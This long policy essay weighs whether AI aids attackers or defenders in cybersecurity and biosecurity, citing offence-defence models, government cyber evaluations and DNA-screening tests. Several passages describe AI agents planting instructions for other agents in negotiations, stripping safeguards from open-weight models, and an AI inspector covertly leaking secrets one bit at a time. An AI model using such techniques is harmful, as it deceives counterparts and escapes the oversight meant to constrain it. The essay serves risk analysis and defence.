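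Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that people have always invented things, seen what went wrong and fixed most of it, and that superintelligence would help them do so again. He agrees that this will keep working for a while. Someone in 5000 BC who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would surely have predicted ruin, without foreseeing the rule of law or democracy. But he argues that institutions need time to adapt and have sometimes had very little. Shortly before the first atomic bomb exploded, Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that it would never go off.

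The two sides disagree about whether AI would speed up defence as much as discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous new technology appears every ten years and society takes twenty years to build a good defence against each one. On average, two dangerous technologies will lack a defence at any time. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but defence only twice as fast, a new danger appears every year and takes ten years to defend against, so the average rises to ten. If AI makes both ten times faster, the average stays at two. Nielsen's conclusion therefore depends on defence speeding up less than discovery. The fire code and the climate negotiations give some reason to expect that, but he has not measured it, and he describes his graphs of the race as aids to intuition rather than rigorous models.

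His fire example also gives some support to the other side. Americans made a flammable country reasonably safe, at a cost that would be very small for a wealthier civilisation. But a fire code can tolerate failures, because a fire in one house doesn't spread to every other house in the world.

### When more effort helps the defender

Defences might improve in a way that Nielsen's comparison of speeds leaves out. The advantage can shift between attackers and defenders even when both increase their efforts equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this often happens.

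The *offence-defence balance* is how much it costs to do harm compared with how much it costs to prevent it. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this balance can change as both sides spend more, although scholars often express it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, a ratio of three to one, $6 million won't necessarily overcome a $2 million defence. A wall along half of a border is of little use, because the enemy can go round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is worth far more than twice as much. France's fortifications against Germany in 1940 didn't cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and the Germans took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have done better.

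Garfinkel and Dafoe model this with a *contest success function*, which gives the attacker's expected success for any levels of investment by the two sides. In their model of an invasion, the attacker can cross the border at any of several points, and the defender doesn't know which ones it will choose. Suppose there are ten points, each with room for at most one unit of troops from each side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. The defender spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates as many as it can at a few points.

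If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses a fifth and gets 0.8 of a unit through. With three units each, the attacker gets 1.2 through. With four each, it gets 0.8 through again. With five each, it gets nothing through, because the defender has enough force at every point to stop the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

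The same thing can happen with flaws in software, which AI may help both sides to find. Take a program with 100 flaws, and suppose that attackers find each flaw with chance *a* and defenders find and fix each with chance *d*. An attacker can exploit only the flaws that it has found and the defender has not fixed. If the two searches are independent, the expected number of these is:

100*a*(1 − *d*)

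Now suppose both sides have equally good tools, so *a* = *d*, and the tools improve. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws open to attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | about 1 |

When tools are poor, attackers find few flaws, but defenders have fixed almost none of those. As both sides' tools improve, attackers can exploit more flaws until each side finds half of all flaws. After that, the number they can exploit falls. Even an attacker that found every flaw could exploit only those the defender had missed.

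If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws. That would help the defender further, because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has already fixed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe checked several of their simplifying assumptions and found that reasonable changes left the basic pattern intact. Other changes do break it.

Slow patching is one of them, because a repair doesn't protect a hospital until someone installs it. If only 70% of repairs arrive in time, the formula becomes 100*a*(1 − 0.7*d), and the number of open flaws falls to about 30 instead of 1 when both sides have nearly perfect tools. If half or fewer arrive in time, the number keeps rising as both sides' tools improve. This is another form of Nielsen's point about institutions, since AI can write a repair in minutes but the hospital takes months to install it.

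The result also fails if the supply of flaws is endless. The defender eventually wins in the model because there are only 100 flaws to find. If there were a million and each side found a thousand, they would on average have only one in common, and the attacker could use the other 999. Software that people and AI systems keep rewriting might stay in this condition indefinitely. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore say that automated tools would decisively favour defence if they let defenders find a large majority of the flaws faster than new ones appeared.

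If a single successful attack is enough for a catastrophe, the chance that at least one flaw is open matters more than the number of open flaws. This applies to the release of a virus that kills billions, though not to thefts from a bank, which can tolerate an occasional loss. With both sides at 0.99, the expected number of open flaws is about 1, but the chance of at least one is still 63%. To bring that chance down to 1%, defenders would have to fix about 99.99% of the flaws.

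The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce it: a defender who fully covers a point can hold it; with enough investment, the defender can cover every point; at lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps; and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4% of the missiles get through. That is four out of a hundred or forty out of a thousand, so the ship takes more hits as both sides fire more missiles. The defender can't prevent this by firing ever more interceptors at once, because they would get in one another's way. Drone swarms might be different, since defending drones can coordinate, hover and take on several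 attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe regard that as far from certain.

They leave pathogens for future work, so applying their conditions here is speculative, but Nielsen's secure buildings look like an attempt to meet the second condition. If every room had clean air, a virus would have far fewer places to spread. Until nearly all rooms were safe, more effort by both sides might mostly help the attacker.

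Garfinkel and Dafoe also distinguish growth in an existing kind of conflict from the appearance of a new kind, and their scaling result applies only to growth. Bostrom's black ball would most likely create a new kind. A civilisation might spend decades closing the gaps in its software and then discover a weapon that nobody had yet built a defence against. If AI kept producing such discoveries, defenders could eventually win each contest and still spend most of their time in the early stage, where attackers do best.

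### Would defenders have the better tools?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that some of the most dangerous uses of AI favour the attacker. An engineered pathogen could spread before anybody had made and distributed a vaccine. The operators of power grids and water systems often leave known flaws unfixed for years, partly because they can't shut the systems down to repair them. The three therefore want governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities from rogue actors, as governments have tried to do with nuclear materials.

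The opposing argument starts from the observation that defenders are usually richer. Governments and large companies can buy far more computing power than a terrorist group can, and they get new AI systems first. In the software example, attackers with *a* = 0.5 would have 25 open flaws to use if defenders had equally good tools, but only 5 if better tools gave defenders *d* = 0.9.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, examines whether such a lead would last as AI became cheaper. Falling costs let more people afford any given capability, but they also let those with the largest budgets afford better systems than before. The leaders can therefore stay ahead while older capabilities spread to everyone else, and they can use the delay to prepare defences.

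The lead shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Once a system does a task about as well as anyone can, extra money buys no further improvement, and poorer actors catch up. In the software example this would help the defender, because when both sides find nearly every flaw, hardly any remain open. With a pathogen it could help the attacker. A terrorist needs only a virus that is deadly enough, not the best one a government could design, and a government with a better AI model would still have to vaccinate people.

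Offence can also have an advantage without making every kind of conflict worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack each other. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be short and do relatively little damage. They do worst when neither has a large advantage, because they need expensive arsenals to deter attacks and the wars that do happen are large. If AI moved the balance steadily towards defence from a world that strongly favoured offence, relations between states could get worse before they got better. But the model offers little reassurance about a weapon that kills billions in a single use, since even a short war with it would be devastating.

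If the cost of an AI task falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a group with a thousandth of a government's budget could afford the government's present capabilities in about five years, or sooner if somebody stole or published the model. A five-year lead is ample time to repair a web browser but probably too little to refit the ventilation in most of the world's buildings, so defenders could secure software and still leave people exposed to an engineered virus.

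## Has AI so far helped attackers or defenders more?

Computer security and biosecurity are the two fields with real evidence about how AI has affected each side. In computer security, AI has made both attackers and defenders much better at finding weaknesses, but defenders are still slow to fix them. Well-staffed software makers have probably gained on balance, while organisations with old and neglected systems are probably less safe than before. The evidence from biology is much thinner. The one large randomised trial found no clear sign that AI let beginners do difficult laboratory work, and AI has so far contributed little to the main defences against pandemics.

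### How well AI can attack a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks and lets models try to take them over. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10.

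AISI also tracks the pace of improvement. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of security tasks, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The current pace is hard to estimate because AISI has run out of difficult tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

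The early networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had already given them access to the network. So AISI spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. It follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that these two OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

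Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limitations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to intrusions. One important protection was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. On the other hand, the models might have done better with a bigger budget or a human guide. The NCSC thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own, but it doesn't take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

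OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the model's release in early August 2026 because safety tests suggested it had critical hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI gave Astra a "Critical" rating for computer security, the first of its models to receive one. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In one OpenAI test using 20 recently published flaws, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered two unknown flaws. AISI considers its own results consistent with the rating.

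An outside assessment was more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives Astra an average success rate of 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra scored 52% for avoiding detection, barely above Sol's 51%, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. If that pattern lasts, monitoring a network closely will remain worthwhile even when its software has many flaws.

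All of these tests measure attack without putting an equally capable AI in charge of the defence, so the rising scores show that attackers could do more than before, but not who would win.

### The defenders' head start

The companies with the best models don't let the public download them. People use these *closed* models through the company's service, where the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, alter it and run it in private. Once it is released, nobody can withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

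This difference gives defenders time. When a closed model acquires a new ability to find flaws, its developer can give trusted defenders access to it and restrict everyone else's. Defenders can then look for the flaws an attacker would find with the model and repair them. Their head start ends when an open-weight model catches up, because any criminal can then run the same searches without safeguards.

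AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the head start of closed models over open-weight ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026 on individual security tasks, and about as well as those of November 2025 on simulated networks. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was a weaker attacker.

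The best closed models' lead over the best open ones has shrunk in months but hardly at all in ability. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. With the older figures (a lag of six to ten months and a doubling time of eight), the ratio is about 1.7 to 2.4. The shorter lead in months still hurts defenders, because repairs take time however good the model is. By convention, someone who reports a flaw waits up to 90 days before publishing it, so that the software's makers can fix it and users can update. A 90-day wait uses up between 40% and 75% of the current lead.

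The lag also varies considerably between models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps, and AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will match them on the same schedule. In the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, performed well below the frontier. The NCSC nonetheless expects open-weight models comparable to Astra in 2027. The head start could also end sooner if someone stole a closed model or found a reliable way around its safeguards.

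Those safeguards also hinder defenders, since a request to find a flaw looks much the same whoever makes it. Axios reports that models had been refusing many requests from professional network defenders. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has a similar programme. A hospital or a small town's water company is unlikely to be among the first admitted to either, and has to wait for its suppliers to find flaws and send fixes.

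### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Project Glasswing is the best record of what defenders did with early access to an advanced AI model. Anthropic launched it in April 2026, giving Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software before letting the public use it. About a month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before.

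Some partners also fixed the flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. Mozilla controls Firefox's code, employs people to maintain it and can send updates straight to users.

Progress was much slower with open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The number of serious flaws fell at every stage between discovery and repair:

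| Stage, as of May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human experts had assessed | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Experts confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers (some without expert assessment) | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but most flaws had not yet been patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The count of patches is low partly because the 90-day period had barely begun for many of the reports, and because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

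After nearly five months, there were still few confirmed fixes. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, Patrick Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two totals. Even using the higher figure, fixing all the findings at that pace would take about 26 years. Many may not need fixing, though. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

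Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its model look powerful, and it has published few details that outsiders could check. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and says he thinks the data is suspicious. But this disagreement hardly affects the comparison between finding and fixing flaws, because Anthropic, Garrity and Schneier agree that maintainers had patched very few of the flaws in open-source software.

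AI can also help with repairs. Anthropic sells a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, and customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. These companies were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to report flaws to an overworked volunteer. That suggests the main obstacle is the human work around a repair (checking that the flaw is real, agreeing on a change, testing it) more than writing the code. Every user then has to install the fix. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, which many are far from able to do.

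### Attacks on real organisations

Reported figures don't yet show the rise in serious attacks that we would expect if AI had given attackers a decisive advantage. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The previous year it counted 204 nationally significant incidents. These totals depend on what victims report and how officials classify it, so the fall may mean little.

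Epoch AI reports a similar argument from sceptics about Mythos. They point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of security tests, and that its release led to no catastrophe.

Attacks changed in the autumn. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports an NCSC warning about several incidents since September in which attackers used autonomous AI tools to break into organisations and disrupt their work. Some of these tools are free to download. The attackers exploited simple weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years, not newly discovered flaws, and AI could find these weaknesses within minutes. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

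So criminals have not needed anything like Astra. The routine weaknesses they exploit would have been cheap to fix at any time in the past decade, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, admits that his advice for dealing with them isn't new. Organisations could once be careless for years before anyone noticed. AI has made that much rarer, and most of them have not yet had any benefit from AI in their own defence.

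The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Evidence since then points more towards attackers. AI's ability to attack has improved faster than AISI expected, and people are finding flaws in open-source software much faster than they are fixing them. Yet the worst attacks that seem technically possible have not happened. Safeguards on closed models may be part of the reason. If so, the months before open-weight models catch up with Astra matter a great deal.

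### Can AI help a beginner do dangerous biology?

Deliberately causing a pandemic takes practical skill as well as information, and much of that skill comes from working in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, because a model's answers to biology questions can't show whether it makes up for a beginner's lack of practical skill. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks relevant to work with viruses.

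On the main measure, completing the core sequence of tasks, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded (four of about 77 people), compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five of about 76). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.7, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

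The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about smaller effects. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would still have missed the difference about 70% of the time. The trial also doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with AI, and someone planning an attack would be more likely to recruit one than to start with a novice.

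The mid-2025 result shows least about later models. AISI's figures for computer security suggest that it may no longer hold at the end of 2026, although abilities in computer security and biology needn't rise together. A model can practise attacking software and get instant results, but it has far fewer chances to learn why a particular person's lab technique keeps spoiling an experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it is difficult to judge how far practical obstacles still hold back people who want biological weapons. It also notes that several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices.

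### Catching dangerous orders of DNA

Many biologists order custom DNA from companies. Careful companies check for known dangerous sequences in these orders and refuse any that look suspicious. AI threatens this defence because it can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the known ones, but the protein may still work the same way.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues, a Microsoft-led group, used AI to design tens of thousands of variants of harmful proteins on a computer and ran them through four screening programs. One program flagged only about 23% of them. The researchers confidentially told the programs' developers about the problem and worked with them on improvements. The improved programs caught on average about 72% of all the variants, and 97% of those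 that seemed most likely to work.

This is the clearest success for defenders in biology. They found a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, and fixed most of it without publishing instructions for attackers. But the researchers never made the proteins, so they only have a computer's estimate of which ones would work. About 3% of the most worrying variants still got through screening, and screening offers no protection at companies that don't use it.

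The repair could be quick because the defence was software. A handful of developers changed their programs, and every company that installed the new version was immediately better protected. Most defences against a pandemic aren't software, so they take longer to improve.

### Why bodies and buildings are harder to patch

Design took up little of the time needed to protect people with Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine two days later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved Moderna those two days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. A year after that authorisation, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries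 had received any dose.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut the 326 days to 100. Its plan depends mainly on work done in advance, such as making prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping factories ready to switch production. AI could help with the prototypes, and perhaps by predicting which candidates will fail in trials, but it can't make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner.

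Early detection has improved more visibly. Many health authorities now look for viruses in sewage, which few did before 2020, and a rise there can show up several days before it does in hospitals. If cases double every three days, responders who get six days' extra warning face a quarter as many cases when they start. But sewage monitoring works best for viruses that people already know to look for. Projects that sequence everything in a sample to look for something new are still small.

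Defences that clean the air work even against germs that nobody has identified. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and switched on lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that seems much safer for skin and eyes than the usual germicidal kind. The lamps cut the level of live bacteria in the air by more than 98% within five minutes. But hardly any rooms have these lamps, and protecting more rooms depends on factories making them, electricians installing them and owners wanting them.

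Cybersecurity and biosecurity differ mostly in how easily defences can be copied. Once a programmer has written a software fix, sending it to a billion phones costs almost nothing, and each phone can install it overnight. With a vaccine, workers have to fill, chill, transport and inject every dose, and some people will refuse it. A bad software update can do serious damage, but engineers can usually reverse it. Regulators insist on long vaccine trials in large part because nobody can withdraw an injection.

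Attackers in biology also have to do physical work, and for now that protects everybody, but they have far less of it to do than defenders. The balance would shift sharply towards attackers if AI removed the shortage of laboratory skill but left the shortage of factories and electricians, and towards defenders if it automated factories first.

The contrast with software has exceptions. The computer systems that run power grids and waterworks are rarely updated, so they are more like buildings than web browsers.

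### What this says about a much more advanced civilisation

The figures for computer security are too uncertain to extrapolate, despite their apparent precision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that length doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, then after ten years a model could complete a task that would take an expert about a year of round-the-clock work. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated three months later, the task would take the expert more than 1,400 years. Neither number is a usable forecast, and AISI itself says that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

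If better tools are eventually to favour the defender in the way Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, the supply of flaws must run out. Mozilla searched Firefox with a good model shortly before searching it with a better one, which found over ten times as many flaws, so the first had evidently missed most of them. This result is consistent with an early stage of the process, when each improvement in tools still uncovers many flaws, but also with a practically endless supply. Searching the same well-maintained program with successive models would help distinguish the two. If each new model finds fewer serious flaws than the last, despite being more capable, defenders are making progress.

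Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more eventually, because models like Mythos will let developers catch flaws before releasing their software. It thinks the dangerous period is now, while people discover flaws faster than they patch them. This is plausible for new software. A post-AI civilisation could also rewrite its old systems from scratch, which is too expensive for most organisations today. But it would also write far more software, and attackers would try to subvert its AI systems too.

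In biology, the main findings of 2025 and 2026 concern limits that a much more advanced civilisation might not have. The novices in Hong's study failed at the laboratory work, which robots might one day do. Vaccines took most of a year because of trials, manufacturing and delivery, and automation could shorten at least the last two. Projecting today's balance forward assumes either that both sets of obstacles will remain or that they will disappear together, and there is little evidence for either assumption.

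The record also provides almost no evidence about the worst cases. A year without a catastrophic attack is likely whether the annual chance of one is one in a thousand or one in twenty. Even at one in twenty, ten such years in a row would happen about 60% of the time. Counts of ordinary break-ins help even less, because most criminals want money and have no reason to cause a catastrophe.

The finding most likely to hold for a post-AI civilisation is that the slowest step sets the speed of a defence. AI helped some of Anthropic's partners find flaws ten times faster, but for open-source software the delay moved to the people who check and install repairs. Such a civilisation could speed up those steps too by letting AI systems test repairs and install them on every machine within a few hours, without waiting for anyone's approval. It would then depend on those systems being trustworthy, because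 they could break every machine just as quickly.

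## Would it foresee dangers better and cooperate against them?

Today's civilisation has failed to notice some dangers and has left nobody with a reason to deal with others. Installing repairs within hours does not help in either case.

The hole in the ozone layer shows how a serious danger can go unnoticed. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone. Even then, scientists expected a slow and modest thinning. In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same loss, but its software marked such low readings as probable errors, and researchers were still checking them. Once governments knew, they acted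 quickly, and in 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs.

Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and by 2019 resistant infections were killing over a million people a year. In June 2018 American regulators approved a new antibiotic, plazomicin, for serious infections. Its developer, Achaogen, filed for bankruptcy the following April. Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant to it, so the company sells very little. Better foresight wouldn't have saved Achaogen, which needed somebody to pay it to keep the drug available.

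A post-AI civilisation would probably notice more dangers than today's, but it is much less certain that it would cooperate better against them. AI could help rivals negotiate and check each other's promises. It could also mislead the public and give great powers new reasons to attack.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make the hopeful case in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which lists AI applications that could lower existential risk. Some would help people understand what is happening, through forecasting and fact-checking, or help them do philosophy, since a society might make a terrible moral mistake without realising it. Others would help groups reach agreements and keep them. The rest deal with specific risks, for example by automating alignment research, protecting AI models from theft or detecting new pathogens early.

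Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people should start building these tools now, partly because even a small speed-up might bring a protective capability into use before the danger it addresses arrives. Anyone can build a useful tool without everybody else's consent, but delaying a dangerous one usually requires it. They suggest that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this. But their article is a proposal and offers little evidence about how well the tools would work.

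### How well AI can forecast

An AI forecaster typically searches the news for relevant facts, looks for similar past events, makes several separate estimates and combines them into one probability. Researchers grade it with a *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

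The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the models can't have memorised the answers. In October 2025 the best model scored about 0.10, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored about 0.08. AI models had already passed the general public, and the institute extrapolated that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. This is only an extrapolation, but it would be no surprise if AI had caught up by now.

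AI forecasts could be very useful even if they were never better than the best humans' forecasts, because there are few superforecasters and AI can work on every question at once. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could trace the implications of each new piece of information across a large store of knowledge and point out which plans it undermines. Such a system could have gone through the satellite's suspicious ozone readings in an afternoon.

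Catastrophes are harder to forecast than the events on ForecastBench. Researchers can grade thousands of forecasts about prices and elections within months, but nobody can yet grade the AI forecasters' 8.5% estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. False alarms are also a bigger problem when the danger is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 new technologies is a black ball, and an AI system recognises 99% of black balls but also flags about 1% of harmless technologies. Among 1,000 technologies, it will flag about 11, of which only one is a black ball. The inventors of the other ten will have good reason to complain about the restrictions, and governments may start to ignore the system. If it flagged only 0.1% of harmless technologies, about half of its alarms would be real.

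### Bargaining through a machine

Negotiators often miss deals that would benefit everyone because they have little time, many parties are involved, or nobody wants to reveal what they would accept. AI could help considerably with the first two problems. A treaty with 30 yes-or-no provisions has about a billion possible versions, and delegations can discuss only a few of them. An AI system given each country's priorities could search for versions that every country would prefer to no treaty.

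Secrecy is more difficult. Suppose one government would give up a weapon for a minimum payment, and another would pay up to a maximum. Each tells its limit to an AI mediator that can't repeat it. If the maximum is at least as high as the minimum, the mediator announces the price halfway between them. Otherwise it says only that there is no deal. Neither government has to tell the other its limit, but both still have a reason to lie to the mediator, because overstating the minimum or understating the maximum moves the halfway price in the liar's favour.

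Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this rule in 1983, assuming that each side's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. In the best-known solution, the two sides exaggerate so much that they agree only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range. They reach 9/16, or about 56%, of the deals that would have benefited both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no rule can capture all of these deals unless an outsider puts in money. A cleverer mediator therefore doesn't solve the problem unless it can check whether the two sides are telling the truth.

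Experiments on AI mediation are encouraging, but they differ greatly from treaty negotiations. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of British people wrote down their opinions on political questions. The AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised the group's favourite in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. But nobody had to act on the statements, and the system didn't check whether the opinions were based on true claims.

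In a 2025 study by Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT, AI agents negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times, following instructions that people had submitted to a competition. Warm, friendly agents reached more deals, while domineering ones tended to take a larger share of the deals they made. Some entrants also used tricks that work only on machines, such as planting instructions for the other agent in a message. A government would need to be very sure that its AI negotiator was immune to such tricks before telling it the lowest price it could accept.

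### An inspector that can keep a secret

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air but couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year. The Soviets, who regarded inspectors as spies, would accept no more than three. The two governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and went on testing underground for decades.

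Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak what they see. They don't give a design, but one might work like this. The two governments build the inspector together, and each checks its hardware and software for hidden instructions. The host government takes it into the site and cuts it off from all networks. The inspector then studies machines, documents and computer records that the host would never show to a foreigner. It gives one answer from a list that both governments agreed on in advance, such as "complies" or "doesn't comply". The host then destroys the inspector's hardware while the other government watches.

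Limiting the inspector to one yes-or-no answer per visit protects the secrets, because each answer carries at most one bit of information. Identifying one location among a million takes about 20 bits, so a treacherous inspector would need about 20 visits to leak a single location, and would have to use every answer to send the secret rather than report the truth.

The same method could work for a treaty on AI. An inspector could examine a data centre's records and confirm that nobody had trained a forbidden system there, without revealing anything about the permitted ones.

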